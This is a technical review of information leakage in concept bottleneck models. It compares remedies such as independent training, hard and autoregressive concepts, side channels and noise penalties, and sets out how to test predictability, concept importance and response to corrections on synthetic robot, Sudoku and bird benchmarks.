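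The labels may also have made the models' concept importances agree less with the concept oracle's. The oracle learned from at most 200 different concept vectors, one per species, which leaves a lot of freedom in how it weights related concepts. But this doesn't explain why the joint model agreed with the oracle less than the sequential model did, since both learned from the same labels. The labels also help the independent model in the bird interventions, because its label predictor has already learned to match each fully corrected concept list to a species.

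The x-ray results don't have this problem, because each knee has its own concept grades. Those grades partly reflect severity, because researchers filled in zeros for some patients. But the oracle receives the same zeros, so they can't explain why the joint models with one concept beat it. They also can't explain why the joint models beat the sequential ones, whose encoders learned from the same grades.

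The audit doesn't establish how much of the failure on the birds comes from the labels. Replacing class-level labels with the workers' marks removes the species lookup but also adds the workers' errors, so either could change the results. The sweep uses only class-level labels except at its end point, and it doesn't include a whole-image encoder trained on image-level concepts alone. Saralajew and colleagues also didn't test corrections. They argue that correcting an ungrounded score gives the label predictor a value with a different meaning from the one it learned, but they don't show how often this makes predictions worse.

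The playing cards allow a cleaner comparison because every label is correct. Furby and colleagues compared how well the concept scores predicted other concepts with how well the true labels did. The difference, or impurity, was 0.26 with fixed hands and 0.19 to 0.21 with varied ones, where 0 means no difference. With fixed hands, the score for the four of clubs could accurately predict the six and nine of diamonds, although those cards never appeared with it. So class-level labels can add to this kind of leakage even when they are correct, but most of the measured impurity was present without them.

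## Can the extra information be removed, and should it be?

Better labels would leave much of the leakage in place, so researchers have also tried to remove it by changing the training or the model. Margeloiu and colleagues favoured the simplest change, independent training, which they suggested may be the only way to achieve all three of their goals.

### What independent training costs

An independently trained label predictor learns only from true concept values, so it can't learn to decode leaked information. For the same reason, it never learns what to do when the encoder is simply unsure. Suppose species A has red wings, species B has blue wings and species C has neither. From the true values of "red" ($c_1$) and "blue" ($c_2$), a linear label predictor could learn these totals:

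$$A=10c_1-10c_2-5,\qquad B=10c_2-10c_1-5,\qquad C=5-8c_1-8c_2$$

The model picks the species with the highest total, which gives the right answer for all three species. Now suppose that in bad light the encoder can narrow the wing colour to red or blue but can't distinguish between them, so it gives each a score of 0.5. A and B then each total −5, and C totals −3. The model picks C, giving it a probability of 79%, although C is the only species the encoder has ruled out.

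A label predictor trained sequentially or jointly would have received such scores in training and learned that they mean A or B. But the same ability lets it decode leaked information.

Independent training is modestly less accurate than joint training when the concept set is complete. In Koh and colleagues' tests, it was about four percentage points less accurate on the birds, and the difference on the x-rays was very small. With 22 of the 112 bird concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga's independent model identified the species correctly only 47.6% of the time.

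Missing concepts probably don't explain all of that drop. Parisini and colleagues reached 83.6% accuracy from the true values of 22 bird concepts. If the two sets are comparable, missing concepts account for about a third of the independent model's errors, and the rest come from the encoder and from the mismatch between true values and scores. A shorter list also makes the encoder's mistakes more damaging, because fewer other concepts can outweigh a wrong one.

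### Passing on only yes or no

The hard model of Havasi and colleagues keeps independent training but removes the mismatch. It does so by averaging the label predictor's answers over the possible yes/no combinations:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid c)$$

In the wing example, "red only", "blue only", "both" and "neither" each get a probability of 25%. For these, the label predictor outputs A, B, an even split between A and B, and C, in that order. The average is 37.5% for A, 37.5% for B and 25% for C. That's better, but C still gets 25% because the model treats the two colours as independent.

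Havasi and colleagues therefore also predict the concepts in sequence, so that each prediction takes the earlier ones into account:

$$p(c\mid x)=\prod_k p(c_k\mid x,c_1,\dots,c_{k-1})$$

Once the model has drawn "red", it can give "blue" a probability near zero, and A and B then get 50% each. With 112 concepts, the model can't add up every combination, so it averages over 200 samples. When a person corrects a concept, the model gives more weight to samples whose earlier concepts fit the corrected value. A correction can therefore change concepts earlier in the sequence as well as later ones.

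Averaging also stops the code from working in the four-value example, where the score for an irrelevant concept revealed the target. Each target value has a probability of one quarter whether the concept is present or absent, so the average is one quarter for every score.

Havasi and colleagues tested these models on the birds and on hospital records of 17,289 patients. The hospital task is to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, used to identify patients who may be deteriorating. They defined its 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", from the patients' vital signs. Both concept sets are complete. The concept columns give the share of cases in which the model got every concept right.

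| Model | Birds: all concepts | Birds: species | Patients: all concepts | Patients: warning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, soft | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
| Sequential, soft | 46.1% | 73.9% | 38.7% | 47.6% |
| Joint, soft, $\lambda=0.1$ | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Joint, soft, $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, concepts in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

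On the hospital records, using yes/no concepts raises the independent model's accuracy by 0.7 points, and predicting them in sequence raises it by another 1.9, making it slightly more accurate than any joint model. So a model with a complete concept set can avoid learned leakage without losing accuracy.

The bird results are harder to interpret, though they look more impressive. The independent and hard models train their encoders for the same objective, so leakage can't explain why the hard model gets the full list of concepts right 20 percentage points more often. A more likely reason is that Havasi and colleagues trained the soft models for 60 passes through the data and the hard one for 150. They also gave the hard models a two-layer label predictor and the soft ones a linear layer. On the hospital records, they trained every model in the table for 20 passes, and the independent, sequential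 and hard models have identical concept accuracy.

The sequence model's two bird figures, 81.4% and 81.7%, are almost equal. With class-level labels, a model that predicts concepts in sequence can identify the species from the first few concepts and predict the rest from the species, so its high concept accuracy may partly reflect species recognition.

The joint model with $\lambda=0.01$ identifies the species with 82.1% accuracy but almost never gets the whole list of concepts right. This clearly shows that target accuracy can stay high without accurate concepts, though it may not describe Koh and colleagues' model with the same $\lambda$. Their model got 3.1% of individual concepts wrong, so about 3% of photographs would have a perfect list even if the errors were scattered at random. The two groups probably scaled the concept loss differently.

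### Why yes/no values aren't enough

Eight yes/no values have 256 combinations, enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own. An encoder trained jointly with hard concepts could use eight of its 112 outputs to identify the species this way. If those eight were right half the time, average concept accuracy would fall by only 3.6 points. The protection in Havasi and colleagues' hard model therefore comes as much from independent training as from the yes/no values. The encoder's mistakes can still reveal something about the species, but with independent training the label predictor can't learn the pattern.

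Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to stop such decoding by not training a label predictor at all. They ask a language model which visible features each class has, and record the answers in a fixed table $M$, with $M_{ij}=1$ if concept $i$ belongs to class $j$. The total for class $j$ is the sum of the scores $s_i$ of its concepts:

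$$t_j=\sum_i s_i\,M_{ij}$$

If dogs and cats both have tails, the score for "tail" adds the same amount to both totals and can't help tell them apart. A label predictor therefore can't use a small difference between the scores for "head" and "tail" as a hidden signal.

But Sun and colleagues also train the encoder on the target. If only dogs have "floppy ears" in the table, the encoder can raise that score for any image it recognises as a dog, whatever the ears look like. They also label each training image only with concepts listed for its class, which encourages the same shortcut as the class-level bird labels. Using a fixed label predictor limits how leaked information can affect the prediction, but it doesn't keep class information out of the scores.

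### A separate place for everything else

None of these methods supplies information that the concepts lack. For incomplete sets, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unlabelled yes/no units $z$, 20 for the hospital records and 100 for the birds. They train the model to maximise

$$\log p(c\mid x)+\log\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid x)}\big[p(y\mid c,z)\big].$$

The $c$ in the second term is the true concept vector, so the label predictor is still never trained on concept scores. Copying a concept into the side channel also adds little, because the label predictor already receives the true concepts.

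Havasi and colleagues also train a small network to predict $z$ from the concepts alone. Users can take $z$ from the image for the most accurate prediction, or from the small network if they need the concepts to explain the whole prediction. Using the small network removes any other information the channel had picked up from the image. The difference in performance between the two options shows how much the model depends on the channel, and Havasi and colleagues use it to estimate how complete the concept set is.

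When they trained on only some of the concepts, the model with its side channel was about as accurate as a joint soft model. With the channel switched off, it was no more accurate than a hard model without a side channel. Corrections still worked, though on the bird data they helped less when only one or two groups of concepts were available.

This is good evidence against Koh and colleagues' worry that a side channel would spoil corrections, but it isn't a guarantee, because a hundred yes/no units could easily encode the species and many of the concepts. The design is also slow on simple data. One pass through the hospital records took 27 seconds for the hard model and 309 seconds with concepts in sequence and a side channel.

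### A penalty on excess information

Almudévar and colleagues keep continuous scores and make extra information expensive. They add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score and give the score a fixed target value, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty for concept $j$ grows with the distance from that value:

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\big(g_j(x)-\mu(c_j)\big)^2,\qquad \mu(1)=3,\quad \mu(0)=-3$$

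The weight $\gamma$ sets how strict the bottleneck is. A person corrects a concept by entering 3 or −3. The label predictor was trained on these values, so the correction doesn't require Koh and colleagues' percentiles.

With the ordinary concept loss, the encoder in the four-value example could make the penalty for its code almost zero by spacing the levels closely. Adding noise prevents this because closely spaced levels blur together. Suppose a score varies around its target value with variance $s^2$. The average penalty is $\gamma s^2/2$, while the noisy score can carry at most $\tfrac12\ln(1+s^2)$ nats of extra information, which is never more than $s^2/2$. Each leaked nat therefore adds at least $\gamma$ nats to the penalty. Since a nat of information can lower the target loss by at most one nat, an encoder that can identify the concepts accurately cannot reduce its total loss by leaking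 once $\gamma$ reaches 1.

The table shows the penalty's effect in three tasks. In two, the model names an object's shape from concepts such as its colour and size, one with images of a robot arm and the other with computer-generated scenes. The third uses 12 groups of bird concepts. "Leakage" is the share of uncertainty about omitted properties that the scores remove for someone who already knows the true concepts.

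| Model | Robot arm: leakage | Robot arm: accuracy | Scenes: leakage | Scenes: accuracy | Birds: leakage | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Hard, in sequence | 28.2% | 24.2% | 18.4% | 29.7% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 2.5% | 100% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
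| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On the robot arm, the strong penalty removes the measured leakage but also three quarters of the accuracy. The hard model's accuracy is slightly lower, at 24.2%, so 24–25% is probably close to what the concepts alone can support. The ordinary model's near-perfect score came mostly from leakage. On the birds, where the concepts are more informative about the target, the strong penalty lowers species accuracy by only four points and concept accuracy by half a point.

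The leakage columns understate the extra information in the scene model and overstate what reaches the label predictor in the hard model. With a weak penalty, the scene model has leakage of only 2.5% but still identifies every shape, when the concepts alone seem to support about 30%. Its scores must therefore contain the shape itself. The measure leaves this out because it covers omitted properties, such as the colour of the floor, and not the target. For the hard model, Almudévar and colleagues measure the scores before the model turns them into yes/no values, so the 28.2% describes information that the label predictor never receives.

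The penalty also made corrections more reliable. Ordinary models sometimes got worse as Almudévar and colleagues corrected more concepts. Models with a weak or medium penalty responded best to corrections, especially when only some concepts had been corrected.

Concept embedding models are the hardest to fix with any of these remedies. Parisini and colleagues found leakage in them at every setting they tried, and raising $\lambda$ reduced it in the probabilities but not in the vectors. The measurements by Almudévar and colleagues partly agree. On the robot arm, an embedding model's vectors reduced uncertainty about the omitted property by 43.2%, more than the 35.0% for a network trained without concepts. In the scenes, however, the reduction was 15.8%, compared with 45.5% for the network trained without concepts. Parisini and colleagues argue that such leakage makes these models hard to interpret,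 however well they respond to corrections.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work that introduced concept embedding models, thinks it is a mistake to try to eliminate leakage. When the concepts are incomplete, a model can exceed the accuracy they allow only by using information beyond the concepts. The robot-arm results illustrate how much accuracy can depend on this information. He cites user studies in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability, and concludes that often nobody will want to use a model without leakage.

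On this view, the task is to put the extra information where it does no harm. He splits each concept's representation into a part $\bar c_i$, which a correction changes, and a remainder $r_i$, which it leaves alone. In a hybrid model, $\bar c_i$ is the concept score and the unlabelled units serve as a shared remainder. Leakage is benign when two conditions hold. The first is sufficiency:

$$I(y;r\mid c)\approx I(y;x\mid c)$$

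Given the true concepts, the remainder $r$ must be as informative about the target as the whole image. If a knee model has concepts for bone spurs but none for a narrow joint space, the remainder must contain what the x-ray shows about the joint space.

The second condition is localisation:

$$I(y;\bar c_i\mid r_i,\hat c_{-i})\approx I(y;c_i\mid c_{-i})$$

Here $\hat c_{-i}$ denotes the representations of all the other concepts and $c_{-i}$ their true values. The part that a person can correct must add as much information about the target as the true concept would. If the unlabelled units also fully encoded the bone-spur grade, the spur score would add none. The label predictor could then predict the target without using the score, and correcting it might have no effect.

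To encourage such representations, he adds a loss calculated with every concept corrected:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb E\big[L_Y\big(f(c,r(x)),\,y\big)\big]$$

For each training image, the model computes its concepts and remainder as usual. It then swaps in the true concept values, keeps the remainder, and predicts the target again. Any error adds to the training loss. In the best case this loss equals

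$$H(y\mid c,r)=H(y\mid c)-I(y;r\mid c).$$

Training can't change $H(y\mid c)$, so the loss can fall further only if the remainder becomes more informative about what the concepts lack. Espinosa Zarlenga uses this to prove that minimising the loss achieves sufficiency. The idea is similar to the remedies above. Havasi and colleagues' side channel already learns alongside true concept values, and without a remainder the loss reduces to independent training of the label predictor.

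However, the proof assumes localisation, and nothing in the loss prevents the remainder from copying a concept. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that training discourages such copying, because neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions first and using the supplied concept is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. To support this, he took an ordinary network with no concept loss and overwrote 22 of its internal units with true concept values during training. Those units came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%, where guessing gives 50%, and corrections improved the network's predictions.

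### The 22-concept experiment

His main example is the hybrid bird model with 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled units, whose largest weights mostly matched an independent model's. In training, $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ had five times the weight of the ordinary target loss. The hybrid identified the species correctly 73.31% of the time, against 47.61% for the independent model. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 93.65% and 93.90%. Corrections raised the hybrid's accuracy further, and after several it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected.

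Without the extra loss, large hybrids and joint models that pass on logits didn't benefit from corrections on this task. But they benefited when Espinosa Zarlenga trained them on all 112 concepts, though less than the independent model did. This suggests that leakage harms corrections most when the concepts are incomplete, and that training can prevent much of this harm.

He also reports that the hybrid has a larger area under its correction curve, and takes this to mean that it is more intervenable. But the area depends on where the curve starts as well as on how much corrections raise it, so a model that starts 26 points higher would have a large area even if corrections did little. Marcinkevičs and colleagues define intervenability by the improvement after an edit.

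The extra loss doesn't work for every design. On a set of animal photographs, using 9 of its 85 concepts, joint models with ordinary soft scores were at first more accurate than the independent model, but lost accuracy as he corrected concepts. Those models have no remainder, so each correction erases the extra information along with the mistake. On a dataset of 717 types of scene, with about 20 images of each, he expected the unlabelled units to memorise the training images. In some models, he randomly switched off 75% of these units during training to make the label predictor rely more on the concepts.

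### Is the objection unfalsifiable?

The hybrid does at least about as well as the independent model on the usual measures (concept accuracy, response to corrections and the label predictor's weights). Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that most complaints about leakage and interpretability are unfalsifiable because the people who make them don't define interpretability. That's a fair reply to anyone who calls a leaky model uninterpretable without explaining what they mean.

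It doesn't answer Margeloiu and colleagues, because their requirement that the target be predictable "from the concepts alone" can be tested. The joint models could have passed the comparison with the concept oracle but failed it. The hybrid fails by design, since 500 of the 522 inputs to its label predictor aren't concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga even uses a similar comparison to show that the hybrid probably leaks, pointing out that it beats an independent model with every concept corrected.

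He accepts that a user can't fully reconstruct how such a model reached its prediction, but regards this as a limit of any model with incomplete concepts, leaky or not. When I(y;x|c) is greater than zero, the concepts can't fully explain the target, but they can still fully explain a prediction. If a model passes only yes/no concept values to its label predictor, anyone who knows those values and the predictor can work out the model's answer exactly, even when it is wrong. With 22 bird concepts, the choice is between a weak classifier whose predictions the concepts fully explain and a much better one whose predictions they partly explain.

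### Facts and purposes

Experiments have settled some of the factual questions in this dispute. Corrections can be useful despite leakage, as the hybrid shows. But partial correction can do harm, even in models trained on full correction. In most of the correction orders that Verghese and colleagues sampled, these models did worse at some point than before any corrections, although the average harm was tiny. Nobody has yet shown how large that harm becomes in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, or whether a preference for simple solutions keeps concepts out of the unlabelled units.

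*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer design meant to reduce the conflict by letting a correction change the unlabelled units too. For each image, the model estimates how the concepts and unlabelled units vary together. Suppose it gives a concept and a related unit each a logit of −2, and estimates that the two move together one for one. If a person corrects the concept's logit to 3, the model also raises the unit's logit by five, to 3.

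That could fix the example in which an extra unit recorded only whether a missing factor agreed with the predicted concept, provided the model had learned the right relationship for that image. Marcou and colleagues report that their model is more accurate than competing models on several incomplete tasks and that corrections still work. Their extra training loss applies only when a person has corrected every concept, so it doesn't directly protect against harm when only some have been corrected.

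Whether a model should predict from the concepts alone depends on what it is for, so more experiments won't settle the question. A radiologist who wants a second opinion may reasonably prefer the more accurate model and accept a partial explanation. A radiologist who has to justify a grade by pointing to named features on the x-ray can't use a prediction that depends on 500 unnamed units. A side channel that the user can switch off serves both, but the second radiologist gets a less accurate prediction.

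People can also use leakage to improve the list of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that when soft scores predict the target much better than yes/no values, the concepts may be irrelevant or too coarse, and an expert could replace or divide them. Havasi and colleagues suggest inspecting the units in the side channel and adding any that mean something to a person to the list, which leaves less information for the unnamed units to supply.

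## What would a fair test of the three properties require?

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, someone still has to check which of the three properties the finished model has. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that joint training falls short on all three, but their evidence for each came from a different model.

| Goal | Data | Concepts in the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Knee x-rays | 1 | Severity errors, compared with the concept oracle's |
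| Concept importance | Birds | 112 | Concept contributions, compared with the concept oracle's |
| Intervenability | Models trained by Koh and colleagues | Full set | A figure reprinted from Koh and colleagues |

Margeloiu and colleagues never ran all three tests on the same trained model. The joint bird model comes closest to failing more than one test. Its contributions agreed poorly with the oracle's, and the version that Koh and colleagues trained with the same $\lambda$ didn't improve when they corrected its concepts. But Margeloiu and colleagues tested predictability only on an x-ray model with one concept, which is a poor substitute for a bird model with 112.

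### Failing one test and passing the others

This gap matters because a model can have any two of the properties without the third. Suppose the target gains 2 points if concept A is present and 1 point if concept B is present, and the encoder outputs only yes/no values.

A label predictor might swap the two weights, giving 1 to A and 2 to B. It still predicts from the concepts alone. If the encoder gets one concept wrong, correcting it lowers the error or leaves it unchanged. But a user who reads the weights will think B matters twice as much as A.

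The target could also include a factor worth 1 point that nobody listed as a concept. A hybrid model could have the right weights for A and B and record the missing factor in an unlabelled unit. Its concept importances would be right and each correction would remove exactly the error that the wrong concept caused, so the model would fail only on predictability.

Finally, a model could apply the original rule exactly and have no extra units, but have an encoder that sometimes confuses A with B. For an image with only A, it detects only B and predicts 1 instead of 2. If a person corrects B alone, the prediction drops to 0 and the error doubles. Correcting both concepts gives the right answer. An accurate correction can therefore increase the error even in a model with perfect importances and no leakage.

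A fair test therefore has to examine all three properties in the same trained model, without retraining it between tests. It should cover each training method, several values of $\lambda$ and perhaps ten random seeds. Espinosa Zarlenga also asks researchers to state criteria that a model could fail, and to vary how incomplete the set of concepts is.

### Predictability

The claim to test is that, among images with the same true concepts, the model's prediction doesn't vary with the target. If the concepts are complete, such images all have the same target, so the test can't detect a violation. The test therefore has to start by measuring completeness.

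That is possible for the fictional robots of *Measuring What Matters*, because its designers wrote the rule. In the main version, each robot gets a score

$$s=6a+8f-3k-2e-16.5.$$

Here $a$ is the number of these five features the robot has: a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears. $f$, $k$ and $e$ are 1 if the robot has pointy feet, knees and elbows, respectively. The robot is a "Glorp" with probability $\sigma(4.2s)$ and otherwise a "Drent".

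Someone who knows all of these features can name the type correctly 99% of the time, but the concept list leaves out elbows. If every combination of features is equally common, the type depends heavily on elbows in 5 of every 32 robots. For those robots, the seven listed concepts allow only 55% accuracy, hardly better than guessing, which lowers the best possible accuracy overall to about 93%.

A model can reliably beat this ceiling only by using information besides its concepts. But elbows are hard to see in the benchmark's 32-pixel drawings, so concept scores can leak little information about them. A better test would leave visible features off the concept list. Without antennae and ear shape, the ceiling drops to about 82%, while an ordinary network gets 88% from the same drawings. Leakage could then lift a bottleneck model about six points above the ceiling.

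Encoder errors can still keep a leaking model below that threshold, so the researcher should also draw each robot twice, with and without antennae. The listed concepts are the same in both drawings, so a consistent shift in the prediction towards "Glorp" would show that the model uses the antennae. Generated labels also rule out an explanation that was possible for the x-rays, because they contain no in-between grades or reader errors that an encoder could improve on.

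Researchers can look for leakage when the full list is complete by using the gap measure of Debole and colleagues, which adds concepts one at a time, starting with the weakest. Suppose that one, two and three true concepts give $F_1$ values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, while the scores give 0.8, 0.8 and 0.85. The gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.05. The last counts as zero, so the average gap is about 0.17. Dividing this by the constant $Z$, which is 1 minus the average $F_1$ from the true concepts (0.33 here), gives a leakage of 0.5.

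An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.10 on the birds, 0.18 on computer-generated shapes and 0.41 on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to predict gender from 39 other attributes. VLG-CBM, which learns its concepts from an object detector, scored 0.06 on the shapes. But its $F_1$ for the target was 0.52, which Debole and colleagues describe as almost random, so its concept scores contained little information that could leak. A low score is reassuring only if the model also predicts the target well.

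The measure also needs a baseline because it counts negative gaps as zero, so chance variation pushes it above zero even without leakage. Researchers could estimate this effect by applying the measure to true concepts with random errors added at the encoder's error rate.

The robots also show how probes, which are newly trained classifiers, can find information that the model doesn't use. Some test robots had types of feet that never appeared in training, and the concept list couldn't express whether those feet were pointy. A probe trained on such robots recovered the foot shape from a concept embedding model's vectors 99% of the time. A probe trained on familiar feet and tested on the new ones was right between 30% and 90% of the time, depending on the seed. The model's own label predictor made little use of the information.

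A last control uses concepts known to be irrelevant. Tapli and colleagues, who got high accuracy using random strings and Roman law as concepts, argue that comparing relevant and irrelevant concept sets should be standard practice. For the robots, hand shape would work as this control, because the drawings show it but the rule ignores it. A bottleneck model trained on hand shape alone should name the type correctly 50% of the time.

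A model would fail on predictability if it beat the ceiling by more than the spread between seeds, if its predictions shifted consistently with an unlisted feature, or if it did better than chance with irrelevant concepts.

### Concept importance

Concept importance means that the model gives each concept the influence it has in the true rule. In the rule for the robots, pointy feet have a weight of 8, knees have a weight of −3, and each of the five other features has a weight of 6. Researchers should compare the ratios between learned weights rather than their absolute sizes, because leaving elbows off the concept list shrinks the other weights in a logistic model.

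Ranked lists would be misleading here. Five features tie for second place, so their order is random even in a perfect model. The top-three lists from two perfect models would both include pointy feet, but on average they would share only 1.8 of their three concepts.

A fair test has to group redundant concepts before comparing weights. If the benchmark splits foot shape into its ten subtypes, five pointy and five flat, the individual weights mean little, as with the mutually exclusive wing colours. The difference between the average pointy weight and the average flat weight should stay at 8, on the scale where a round head counts for 6.

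Weights alone wouldn't show what information the scores contain. Suppose the score for "round head" also rises when a robot has antennae. Antennae then affect the prediction through both their own score and the head score, even though both weights may look right. To catch this, the researcher can redraw a robot with one listed feature changed and measure how much the prediction shifts. Both checks are necessary because a model may have the right weight for knees but an encoder that can't detect them.

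The baseline is a set of independent models trained from different seeds, much as in Espinosa Zarlenga's comparison of bird models. A joint model fails if its grouped importances are clearly further from the true rule than those of the independent models.

One experiment with the robots shows that a wrong importance can go unnoticed and still matter. The researchers required the weight on knees to be zero or positive, as a practitioner with a mistaken belief might, and the fitted weight became zero. Accuracy on the training concepts fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%. Before any corrections, the constrained model was more accurate on test robots than the model with the right sign, because the encoder detects knees no better than chance and the constrained model ignored them. But correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight for the model with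 the right sign.

### Corrections

The claim about intervention should cover any set of concepts a person might correct, not just the full list. With five concepts, this is easy to check exhaustively. Each concept is either corrected or not, so there are $2^5=32$ subsets. There are $5\times2^4=80$ ways to add one more correction to a subset, and $5!=120$ orders in which to correct all five.

Verghese and colleagues checked all of these subsets and orders on artificial data, with 2,000 test cases per dataset. The encoder processes each case once, and the label predictor runs once per subset for each case, or 64,000 times per dataset. The 120 orders need no further runs, because each is a path through the 32 subsets.

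A fair test would report results by subset, because counting orders can exaggerate a small problem. Each single correction starts $4!=24$ of the 120 possible orders. If four of the five single corrections increase the loss and every other subset reduces it, then 96 orders (80%) pass through a harmful state, although only 4 of the 32 subsets are harmful. A harmful pair of corrections comes first in 12 orders.

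A fair test also requires reporting the size of the harm. As the unlisted concepts gained influence in Verghese and colleagues' artificial data, a larger share of correction orders caused harm and correcting every concept did more harm, but the largest harm from a partial correction did not grow.

The ten x-ray concepts have 1,024 subsets, few enough to check in full. Researchers have to sample subsets of the bird concepts. Verghese and colleagues sampled random orders for correcting concepts, but they point out that people follow some policy when they choose what to correct. A test should therefore also include orders that a person would plausibly use.

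Some partial corrections create impossible combinations, such as a wing marked as both entirely red and entirely blue. In the example with A and B, a correction did harm because it fixed only one of the two mixed-up concepts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* and Koh and colleagues avoid this by correcting concepts in groups. A fair test would report group corrections separately from single ones, since harm from an impossible combination is weaker evidence against a model.

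Another control separates the benefit of entering a concept's true value from the effect of overwriting the model's score. In the robot experiments, the researchers repeated each correction but entered the model's own yes/no answer, so no concept's answer changed. The table gives the change in accuracy on the robots they intervened on.

| Model and concepts | Own answers entered | True values entered |
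|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck, seven concepts from the rule | 0.0 points | +25.4 points |
| Concept embedding model, same concepts | −16.4 points | +18.0 points |
| Label-free bottleneck, concepts written by a language model | −7.8 points | −7.8 points |

For the label-free model, using the true concept values worked no better than using the model's own answers. The researchers conclude that such models depend on leaked information, which any overwriting destroys. That's probably part of the explanation, but they also replaced the label-free scores with the 5th or 95th percentile of the training scores, as Koh and colleagues did with logits, and such extreme values could do harm on their own. Testing several replacement values would help separate the two causes.

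People also make mistakes. In the next table, a simulated expert or a language model checks the concepts most likely to change an ordinary bottleneck model's prediction. The expert is right about each concept 80% of the time. The language model, which is given a larger version of the drawing, is also right about 80% of the time on average.

| Concepts checked per robot | Perfect corrections | Simulated expert | Language model |
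|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to 1 | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to 3 | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

With the simulated expert, checking more than one concept makes the result worse, probably because the expert starts to overwrite values that the encoder had right. The language model doesn't help at all, though its average accuracy is about the same as the expert's. It makes mistakes mainly on knees, where it does no better than chance and the encoder most needs correcting. When the researchers gave it the expert's answers for knees only, accuracy with up to one correction rose from 83.9% to 88.5%. A test with imperfect people therefore has to record how many concepts they get wrong and which ones.

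A model would fail on intervention if replacing its predicted concept values with the true ones did not improve its performance, or if correcting a plausible subset of them raised the loss by more than sampling error and by enough to matter for the task. It would pass with a warning if it avoided both failures only when the person making the corrections made no mistakes.

### What the synthetic benchmark supplies

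*Measuring What Matters* provides much of the material for such a test. Its program can draw 7,680 different robots, in colours unrelated to their type. Researchers control the rule, how common each feature is, how blurred the drawings are and how many concept labels are missing. They can also present the robots as text or tables.

The main experiments compare four concept-based designs with an ordinary network, using ten seeds. With the seven concepts from the rule, perfect corrections raised the ordinary bottleneck model to 92.0%, about four points above the network. The researchers then tried the 12 concepts that an annotator might list after seeing only the training robots, with six subtypes of foot in place of "pointy feet". Even when every concept was corrected perfectly, the model reached only 85.7%, about two points below the network.

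The cause was the concept list, which didn't cover a subtype of foot that 40% of the robots in the test set had. The subtype was missing from training, so all six foot concepts were false for these robots. The corrected model was right on 77% of them and 92% of the others. Three of the four designs can pass on information besides the concepts, but with this list none of them beat the network either.

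The high accuracies quoted earlier for this benchmark, such as 97.3% after full correction, come from a different version of the rule, under which 87.5% of robots are Glorps. The model's 83.9% before correction was therefore worse than always answering "Glorp". Corrections still help to find the rare Drents, but accuracy alone is a poor measure of that.

In a second part of the benchmark, models check completed Sudoku boards. Each of the 27 concepts represents whether one row, column or block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. A model may abstain on difficult boards, and the researchers set its threshold for abstaining to reach 99% accuracy on the rest. With clear images, the ordinary network classified 2.6% of the boards and the bottleneck model 79.8%. With blurrier images, the accuracy of the bottleneck model's concepts fell from 97.5% to 92.3%. This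 raised the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from a quarter to more than half, and the model then classified only 58.8% of the boards.

The Sudoku results also show that importance can fail even when the concepts are perfect. When the researchers entered all the true concept values for boards that broke two constraints, the bottleneck model's label predictor gave the boards an average 89% probability of being valid. Under the true rule, a single broken constraint makes a board invalid regardless of the other 26, but the predictor had learned to treat it as one piece of evidence among many.

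Several requirements remain unmet. The ordinary bottleneck model in these experiments is trained independently, with its label predictor learning from true concept values, so the results don't test ordinary joint training, the main target of Margeloiu and colleagues' critique. The researchers know the true weights but don't report how closely the learned ones match them. They correct up to one, three or all concepts, following one policy for choosing them, although seven concepts have only 128 subsets. Their leakage scores come from a single seed, and no people took part. The generator could support most of the missing tests without new labelling.

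### From drawings to photographs

A failure on synthetic data is more informative about real images than a pass. A failure shows that a training method can produce the fault, which may appear wherever the same conditions hold, while a pass shows only that the robot drawings didn't bring it out. The robots' features vary almost independently and have exact labels. In photographs, features occur together, parts are hidden and annotators disagree. Photographs also have backgrounds, poses and lighting that a concept score could encode. *Measuring What Matters* warns against treating good results on its benchmark as evidence that a model is safe to deploy.

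Its researchers did repeat one comparison on real images. They used images of 25 bird species, with the original image-level labels for 312 attributes, and skin-lesion images that clinicians had labeled for seven concepts.

| Data | Source of the concepts | Before correction | After correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | People | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| Birds | Vision-language model | 84.8% | 44.5% |
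| Skin lesions | People | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Skin lesions | Vision-language model | 69.7% | 68.8% |

As with the robots, corrections help when people supplied the concept labels but not when a vision-language model did. However, the bird results come from one seed, and most of the change appears only when someone corrects more than ten attributes. After up to ten corrections, the two bird models were at 42.5% and 83.3%.

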